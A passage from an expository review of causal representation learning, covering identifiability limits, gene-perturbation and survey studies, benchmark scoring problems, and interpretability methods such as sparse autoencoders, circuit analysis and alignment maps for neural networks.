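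A method can fail because its assumptions are false or because training doesn't find the solution that the proof describes. The first method seems to have failed because its assumptions were false. For the other two, the researchers suspect both causes. They had reproduced the methods' published results on synthetic data and tried many training settings, so simple mistakes probably don't explain the failures.

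Later work suggests that training details matter a great deal. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 realistic simulated images and 3 million video frames with known causes. Using this benchmark, Li and colleagues found that how much a causal constraint helped depended strongly on the task used to train the network, such as reconstructing images or filling in missing parts. Identifiability proofs usually leave out this dependence because they assume that training succeeds.

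### Gene perturbations

Single-cell experiments provide real interventions on a large scale. In Perturb-seq, biologists disable, weaken or activate chosen genes and then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (De la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of about 108,000 leukaemia cells, with 105 single-gene perturbations and 131 perturbations of two genes. The analysis keeps the 5,000 genes whose activity varied most.

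Changing one gene doesn't necessarily change just one hidden variable. A gene often takes part in several biological processes, and other genes may partly replace it if it stops working. Disabling it is a perfect intervention on the gene but a soft intervention on several processes. The theorem behind the method requires each intervention to target one hidden variable. Partly to fit this requirement, De la Fuente and colleagues make each variable a weighted combination of processes, so that a perturbation can affect many processes while targeting one variable.

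To make the variables easier to interpret, they calculate each process's activity mainly from a published list of its genes. They then check whether perturbing a gene changes the processes it belongs to more than others. If a gene belongs to four processes and three are among the 100 most changed, the score is 75%. This check can expose badly named processes, but the score may be partly automatic because the perturbed gene's own activity is used to calculate the activity of those processes.

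Another way to test the variables is to use them to predict the results of new experiments. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that separates hidden variables that respond to perturbations from those that don't. They trained it on single-gene perturbations and tested it on 112 unseen pairs. Its typical error was 0.447, compared with 0.489 for the best of three standard prediction methods and between 0.498 and 0.613 for four large pretrained models.

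However, a formula that adds the effects of the two single perturbations had a slightly lower error across all measured genes (0.442 against 0.449), though it was much worse at explaining variation between individual cells. The formula has no hidden causal variables, so predicting these pairs well is weak evidence that a model has found the right ones.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their learned graph with known biology. They named each variable after the gene whose perturbation affected it most, and found several established relations, such as the influence of TP73 on CDKN1A, a gene that helps stop cell division. They present this as a plausibility check. To judge the whole graph, we would also need to know how many established relations it misses and how many of its other arrows are false. New perturbations could test some of those arrows, especially where the graph's prediction differs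 from the sum of the single effects.

### Hidden values in social surveys

Researchers cannot randomly assign cultural values, but they can compare survey responses across countries. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) treat each country's responses as the result of unknown interventions on a shared causal model. They used 85,851 responses to 37 questions from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey and specified three hidden variables with three levels each.

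They named the variables after training, according to the questions each one influenced. "Economic hardship" affected answers about hardship, "demographics" those about age and marital status, and "cultural conservatism" those about religion, work ethic and jobs. The model was trained without the survey's topics, but its variables largely matched them. Hardship and conservatism also resembled the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare cultures. Venezuela, surveyed during an economic crisis, had an extreme value for hardship.

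This is reasonable evidence for the names, though agreement with a familiar map can't rule out a better but less familiar description. The evidence is weaker for the model's arrows, which suggest that hardship and demographics influence conservatism. Garg and colleagues found the same variables without assuming that countries differ in only a few mechanisms, but they say the graph would be arbitrary without that assumption. "Demographics" is also a poor target for an intervention because it combines age and marital status.

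The model assumes, without testing, that people with the same hidden values have the same probabilities of giving each answer in every country. If people in two countries understood a question about religion differently, their answers could wrongly appear to show a difference in conservatism. One test would be to fit the model separately to several groups of countries and compare which questions each variable affects.

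To test the method on known interventions, the researchers had a language model write profiles of imaginary Americans, change their party or their view on one of four issues, and answer 27 questions as each person. The method received 11 sets of 1,000 responses, with no information about what had changed. It found variables for all five topics, but those for regulation and immigration also contained information about party. It also detected that views on regulation strongly influenced views on poverty. The causal relations came from the language model, so this tests the method and not any theory of American opinion.

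In simpler simulations with three hidden variables, the method had an error of 0.26 in identifying which variables had been changed in each environment, lower than the alternative ways of fitting the same model. But only 9 of the 36 possible changes were real, so answering "no changes" every time would have given an error of 0.25. Removing the requirement that changes be large enough to detect improved the model's predictions but raised the error to 0.55, so choosing the model that predicted best would have given a worse account of the causes.

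### What limits scale

Many identifiability theorems require one or two experiments for each hidden variable, so the number of experiments is one limit on how many variables can be identified. The theorem by Jiang and colleagues requires two environments for each variable that responds to perturbations, plus a reference. The 105 single-gene perturbations could therefore support at most 52 such variables. The models tested had up to 105 hidden dimensions, so the theorem may not cover the largest ones.

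Targeting several variables at once can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but how well the variables can be recovered still depends on the kind of intervention. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) proves that they can be fully recovered if the interventions are sufficiently varied and cut variables off from their causes. With soft interventions, which need not cut these links, each recovered variable may still be mixed with its direct and indirect causes. This is a concern in biology, where disabling a gene is usually a soft intervention on a process.

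Sample size is another limit. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier guarantee for linear models in which the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where n is the number of samples. Halving the guaranteed error would take 16 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Small environments cause difficulties too. Garg and colleagues show that reliably detecting a changed mechanism from N samples requires

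$$\mathrm{KL} \ge \frac{2(1-\eta)^2}{N}$$

KL measures how much the distribution has changed, and η is the largest acceptable sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed change. The survey had between 382 and 4,018 responses per country, so the minimum change is about ten times as large for the smallest sample as for the largest.

Searching for the graph takes far more computation as variables are added. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without loops, and ten allow about $4\times10^{18}$. The survey method includes every arrow that fits a causal order and measures the arrows' strength after training, so it doesn't have to choose individual arrows during training. But the last variable in the order then needs a separate distribution for every combination of its causes' values. With three levels per variable, there are 9 combinations for the last of three variables and 19,683 for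 the last of ten. Fitting the three-variable model to the World Values Survey took about nine hours on a computing cluster.

Most methods also require the user to choose how many variables to find. When Garg and colleagues set the number to two instead of three, demographics and conservatism merged into one variable. Predictive accuracy may not show which number is right. In the gene experiments, prediction errors for unseen pairs barely changed between 10 and 105 hidden dimensions, even for methods that performed very differently from one another.

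The largest of these problems are much bigger in data than in the number of variables anyone has verified.

| Data | Hidden variables | Size | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel | 5 | 60,000 images | Known settings |
| Leukaemia cells | Up to 105 | About 108,000 cells | Unseen gene pairs and known biology |
| World Values Survey | 3 | 85,851 responses | Survey topics and an established cultural map |
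| Answers from a language model | 5 | 11,000 responses | Known interventions |

### Benchmarks with one list of right answers

When researchers know the factors behind a dataset, they often score a method by the average correlation between its learned variables and those factors. This treats one valid description as the only right answer. If a benchmark lists the positions of the two particles as the factors, a method that learns the sum and difference of the positions scores only 0.71, even in the tray example, where the sum and difference are the better choice.

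The score isn't a reliable measure of mixing either. The particle mixtures C and D score 0.89 against the positions, although each mixture depends on both positions. The first method scored roughly the same on the simulated light-tunnel images. Counting wrong arrows doesn't solve the problem, because the graph for the positions has no arrows, and neither does the graph for their sum and difference.

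*Who Guards the Guardians?* uses an electrical circuit with an ambient temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage to show that even the number of variables can be open. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so temperature and current are enough to calculate the other two. A benchmark that lists all four may penalise a model for learning only those two. In the paper's simulations, scores based on predicting the listed factors fell when a model left out a factor that depended on two others, even though the model had lost no information. The correlation score, by contrast, was perfect for a model that kept only one of ten independent factors, because it ignored the factors without a match. It was also 0.83 for pure noise when there were only two samples per learned variable, so researchers should always report the score of a random representation.

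Scores based on prediction can also mislead when the true variables cause one another. In the gene example with regulator Z and trait Y := 2Z + noise, a learned variable that measures Z perfectly and nothing else explains 80% of the variation in Y. A high score for Y therefore doesn't mean the learned variable measures Y separately from Z.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called T-MEX, which checks whether learned variables measure what they are supposed to. The researcher states which true variables each learned variable should depend on. A statistical test then checks whether the learned variable still depends on each true variable when all the other true variables are known. The score is the number of disagreements between the stated dependencies and the test results, so lower is better. In one simulation, a learned variable was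 meant to measure a single common cause. A well-trained version averaged 0.12, while a deliberately mixed version scored 2, even though it still explained 94% of the variation in the intended cause.

How fully the variables must be separated depends on the task. Someone who only wants to adjust for several common causes can leave them mixed together, provided no information is lost. Yao and colleagues also tested the T-MEX score on videos from a randomised experiment on how exposure to a pathogen affects grooming in ants. They trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming. Among the models with more than 80% accuracy, those with a perfect T-MEX score gave, on average, better estimates of the effect of exposure.

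T-MEX requires a one-to-one match only when the task needs one, but it still requires measurements of the true variables and a choice of which to list. If the list contained the particles' positions, T-MEX would count their sum and difference as mixtures.

A benchmark can treat redescriptions equally by scoring predictions of what people will observe after an action. Researchers would choose the actions in advance, withhold some from training, and compare each model's predicted images or measurements with the real results. A model that uses positions and one that uses their sum and difference could both get full marks, as long as each correctly translates the actions into its own variables. The gene experiments suggest including actions whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, since otherwise a model with no hidden variables may do just as well. Users could then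 choose among the successful models based on which variables they can understand and change.

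## Variables found inside trained neural networks

Researchers can rarely check the hidden causes of an image, but they can read every number a trained neural network computes, set any neuron to any value, and rerun the network as often as they like. The network's wiring is also itself a causal model, which is why Jørgensen and colleagues exempted individual neurons from their doubts about learned variables. These properties make a trained network a good place to look for one correct set of higher-level variables, if any system has one.

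A network's neurons are valid variables but explain little, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers rewrite the network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce) in terms of new variables and then work out what these mean. Others start from a causal model that people can read and search the network for variables that behave like those in the model.

### Sparse autoencoders

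A network may represent more properties than it has neurons. Each property then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap, which causes little confusion as long as few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It takes the activations x at one point in the network and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

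Researchers call the entries of f "features" and the whole set a "dictionary". The dictionary is usually much larger than x, but the function σ sets most features to zero. Each active feature adds its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

where S penalises having many active features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To name a feature, researchers read passages in which it is active or ask a language model what those passages have in common.

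In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The layer they chose has 768 activations for each word or word fragment. Their dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 features, and the smallest used about 35 of its features at a time.

Sparsity can rule out arbitrary rotations of the variables, as it did when each measurement depended on only a few hidden causes. Many researchers therefore hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the features a network really uses.

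### Same data, different features

To test this hope, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, as it processed the same 8 billion word fragments in the same order.

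An algorithm then paired the features of one dictionary with those of the other to maximize the average similarity between paired directions. It did this once for the directions that detect features and once for the directions that reconstruct activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. This threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions 45 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.71, yet only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B.

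Even with nine training runs on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, one was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the nearest feature in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for older autoencoders, which penalise the total size of the active features, than for newer ones, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies that used the older kind with smaller dictionaries had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

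As with other learned variables, matching features one by one can miss agreement between two dictionaries. The features in one dictionary reconstruct the activations fairly well, and the features in the other can be computed from the activations, so each set of features can be approximately computed from the other.

### Splitting and combining features

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of enlarging the dictionary. They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be broken down further.

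To test completeness, they added features from a 1,536-feature dictionary to a 768-feature one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the added feature had supplied new information, and if it rose, that information was already in the smaller dictionary and was now counted twice. Many features were new, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

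Larger dictionaries also split features. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. But the penalty on active features can also make an autoencoder combine things that are better kept apart, so a larger dictionary doesn't always give finer detail. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, it needs only one, so the penalty is smaller.

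Both dictionaries describe the same nine objects, but they suit different interventions. In the smaller dictionary, making an object blue means turning on the blue feature and turning off the previous colour. In the larger one, it means replacing "red square" with "blue square" or "red circle" with "blue circle", depending on the shape.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real features were combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time.

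The parts are informative, but together they explain only 55% of the variation in the directions. Some of the remaining variation may be specific to Einstein, since there are other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

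### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The variation among dictionaries might be a fault of sparse autoencoders rather than a fact about networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. (The lamp controlled by two staircase switches follows the same rule.)

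They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, so that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also started from the other end, with algorithms that compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To find out whether some neurons represent "at least one", researchers swap values between runs:

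1. Run the algorithm on the inputs (0, 0), but give "at least one" the value it would have for (1, 0). The algorithm now answers 1.
2. Run the network on (0, 0), but copy the activations of the chosen neurons from its run on (1, 0).
3. Check whether the network also answers 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often a network and an algorithm give the same output after corresponding internal values in each are swapped for those from another input. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found that both could be located in the network with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

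When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on many tasks have fewer possible explanations. However, a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

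Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. A network may compute the same thing in two places, and a system can have several sound coarse models. But a researcher who finds one perfect circuit may easily present it as the only mechanism, and the usual tests wouldn't reveal other circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter forms of causal abstraction could help, because they require an account of the parts an explanation leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

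### Why an unrestricted search always succeeds

In large networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible change of coordinates for the activations at each layer. They then swap some of the new coordinates between runs and reverse the map to return to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's.

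*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm will fit almost any network. In the XOR network, for example, the four inputs produce four different sets of activations at a given layer. An unrestricted map can assign these any coordinates, so the first coordinate can record whether at least one bit is 1, the second whether both are, and the third which of the four inputs it was.

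We now repeat the swap above by starting from the coordinates for (0, 0), changing the first one from 0 to 1, and applying the map in reverse. No real input produces this combination of coordinates, so we were free to decide which activations it stands for. We choose activations from which the network answers 1, such as ones close to those for (1, 0), so the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. We can arrange every other swap in the same way, and we could have done so just as easily with "only the first" and "only the second". The agreement between the network and the algorithm therefore comes from the map, which works like a lookup table.

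The general theorem assumes that:

- there are at most countably many inputs, which leaves plenty of unused activations;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every answer is reachable from some activations at each layer;
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network already solves the task.

The last assumption matters because, without a swap, the map and its reverse cancel out, so the network gives its own answer. The theorem covers only swaps of values that real inputs or other such swaps can produce.

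In practice, researchers have to learn the map from data, but this is possible too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

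Here researchers choose the map by whether its results suit the algorithm, much as Sofia decided which actions counted as interventions by whether the results suited her model.

### What restrictions on the map achieve

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, in effect rotations and reflections of the activations. Researchers can't choose separately where a rotation sends each unusual combination of coordinates, because its effect on a few directions determines its effect on every combination of them. So if one rotation works for thousands of swaps, that is some evidence about the network.

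A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. In a smaller network, certain variables seemed easier to find in the early layers when linear maps were used, but this difference disappeared with flexible maps.

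However, a linear map can find only what the network represents linearly, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts in other ways. In GPT-2, for example, activations for the days of the week form a circle. Researchers could use more flexible maps to capture such cases, but they have no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Even linear maps may do some computation that the network doesn't, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

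Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input, not only on new examples of the old kind. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the flexible map failed, as we would expect of a lookup table.

Neither restriction guarantees a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 solutions using whole neurons, with no change of coordinates at all.

### Similar representations in different models

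If separately trained networks arrived at the same variables, that would suggest the variables reflect more than one training run. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that the representations of vision and language models were more similar in larger models.

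Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the standard measures inflate the scores of large models. Scores that compare the overall pattern of similarities tend to rise with the number of activations per input, even for unrelated models. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

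The correction is to shuffle the data so that each image has the wrong caption, and to repeat the whole calculation many times. Let τ be a score that unrelated data would exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{max}-\tau},\;0\right)$$

If the original score is 0.5, τ is 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. It reduced the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. But a local measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, kept its correlation of about 0.85. The models became more alike in which items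 were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Later work has tried to explain the disagreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates relations from distances at local and global scales, and concludes that models share relational structure more than exact geometry. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers disagree because some use stronger criteria for similarity than others. They add that the training method and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

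This is good evidence that different networks learn some of the same structure, as we might expect if natural latents are common, although similar training data may explain part of the agreement. It doesn't show which variables to use, because rotating a set of points changes neither the distances between them nor which points are neighbours. One model could use the positions of two particles and another could use the suitably scaled sum and difference of those positions, and the two models would agree perfectly on every measure above.

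### Proofs for language and image models

To single out particular variables, researchers need an identifiability result. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove one step towards this for language models. They suppose that hidden concepts, such as tense or sentiment, generate both a text and the word that follows it. A model trained to predict the next word then has a representation of the text x that is approximately

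$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell\mid x)\big] + b$$

Here $z_i$ is a concept, and each term in brackets lists the logarithms of the probabilities of its values, given the text. If a review makes positive sentiment 99% probable and negative sentiment 1% probable, these logarithms are about −0.01 and −4.6. The matrix A mixes the logarithms for all the concepts. The result holds only if the possible next words are varied enough, the text almost completely determines the concepts, and the concept probabilities differ little from one next word to another.

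The formula gives a theoretical reason to use linear maps, a choice that otherwise rests on experience. It still leaves many ways to undo the mixing, so Liu and colleagues also assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text. The three conditions depend only on the joint state of all the concepts, so if they hold for two yes-or-no concepts, A and B, they also hold for the pair A and "A and B differ". As with the staircase switches, choosing between these pairs requires something else, here the sparsity assumption.

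*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for models that generate images from text. It treats a high-level concept as the effect of an arrangement of simpler ones, so that "bicycle" depends on wheels, a frame and handlebars in suitable positions. The data determine each visual concept separately, up to reordering and a separate invertible function of each concept, if the image preserves enough information about the concepts, the probabilities are smooth, and the graph linking the concepts has few enough connections.

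Kong and colleagues base their requirement that connections be few on causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. The weather station example is a reason to doubt this principle, since its simplest graph uses the anomaly instead of temperature.

### Can researchers change one concept at a time?

Researchers can test features on concepts they already know. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

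The features looked well separated by the usual tests. Most tracked only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Simple classifiers trained on the labels found the concepts more reliably, unless the concepts were very strongly correlated in the training data.

The researchers then intervened on each value of a concept by taking the feature that correlated best with that value and setting it to five times its highest normal activation. Another classifier measured how much every concept changed in the model's final layer. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the total effect on the values of all the other concepts, so a higher score is better. The table gives average scores for training data in which the concepts were only weakly correlated.

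| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Fixed number of active features (Top-K) | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between texts | 0.29 | 0.37 |

In every case, the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. But the totals include side effects on seven to nine other values, so a score of 0.29 means a typical side effect was a bit less than half as large as the intended one. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may have made the side effects worse.

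When the researchers changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. The features therefore didn't interfere with each other, but each still affected several concepts. The effects of the two heaters also add up, but neither heater can warm one room without warming the other. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers can't establish that two concepts are independent by showing that their features don't interact. They have to change one concept and see what happens to the other.

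### What a claim about a network should specify

Joshi and colleagues argue that many claims about networks go further than the evidence for them, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If some activations predict refusal, researchers can conclude that those activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, they can conclude that the change has this effect on the prompts they tested. Neither result shows what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered, or whether the model has other mechanisms for refusal.

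They therefore ask researchers to state exactly which quantity they want to know, which interventions would determine it, and which explanations the evidence can't distinguish. In the XOR example, those explanations would include all 45,543 readings of the circuits. A researcher could still make any claim that is true of every reading, such as that the network answers 1 for (0, 1).

On this account, what researchers can identify depends on which tests they can run. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a new kind of intervention could rule out many of the explanations that now fit a network equally well. Causal identifiability in this sense requires a clear statement of what the available evidence leaves open, but not a true list of concepts.

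### Are variable definitions subjective?

A more radical view is that the choice of variables is unavoidably subjective. Causal inference can begin only once someone has defined the variables, so its methods can't supply the definitions or confirm that they are right. The choice also determines which hypotheses researchers can test. When researchers explain a language model's reasoning, for example, they have to decide whether the units are words, sentences or whole steps.

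According to this view, learning the variables from data is still subjective, because people choose the data, the form of the input and the algorithm's assumptions. They then judge those assumptions by whether the results look right on familiar examples. The restriction to linear alignment maps is one such choice.

The history of the field gives the view some support. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced a language model's factual knowledge to particular layers. A year later, Hase and colleagues found that this tracing didn't predict which layers were best to edit, and in 2025 Wang and Veitch found that edits at random locations could work just as well. More precise interventions may not fix such problems, because even a precise intervention is hard to interpret when the variable it changes is badly defined.

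The proposed solution is to make the subjective part public. Researchers would define each variable in ordinary language, use a language model to apply the definition to texts, and have people check a sample of the results. They would publish the definition and labelling procedure along with the code. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that doesn't increase the provider's legal liability" would be separate variables, and anyone who disagreed with a definition could examine a hundred examples and propose a better one. The approach is modelled on John Snow's 1854 cholera investigation, in which he went door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water.

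The strongest reply is that people choose a variable but not how it behaves. Doctors could define total cholesterol precisely and agree on every measurement, but setting the total to medium would still have different effects depending on how they did it. Experiments would reveal this whatever the doctors thought of the definition. A feature with no familiar name could also predict the effects of new interventions better than one that every labeller recognised. Human recognition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good causal variable.

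Someone who holds the radical view can correctly reply that people also choose which interventions and outcomes to test. Those choices are why a network can have several good sets of variables. But once people have chosen, the results can prove them wrong, which isn't what "subjective" usually suggests.

Publishing definitions is worthwhile on either view, because nobody can repeat a test of "helpfulness" without knowing what the word meant. It would also show whose concept the variable represents, which matters because people disagree about, for example, whether seals are graceful. Researchers should also list the actions that count as interventions on the variable, and publish predictions for some actions that nobody has tried yet.
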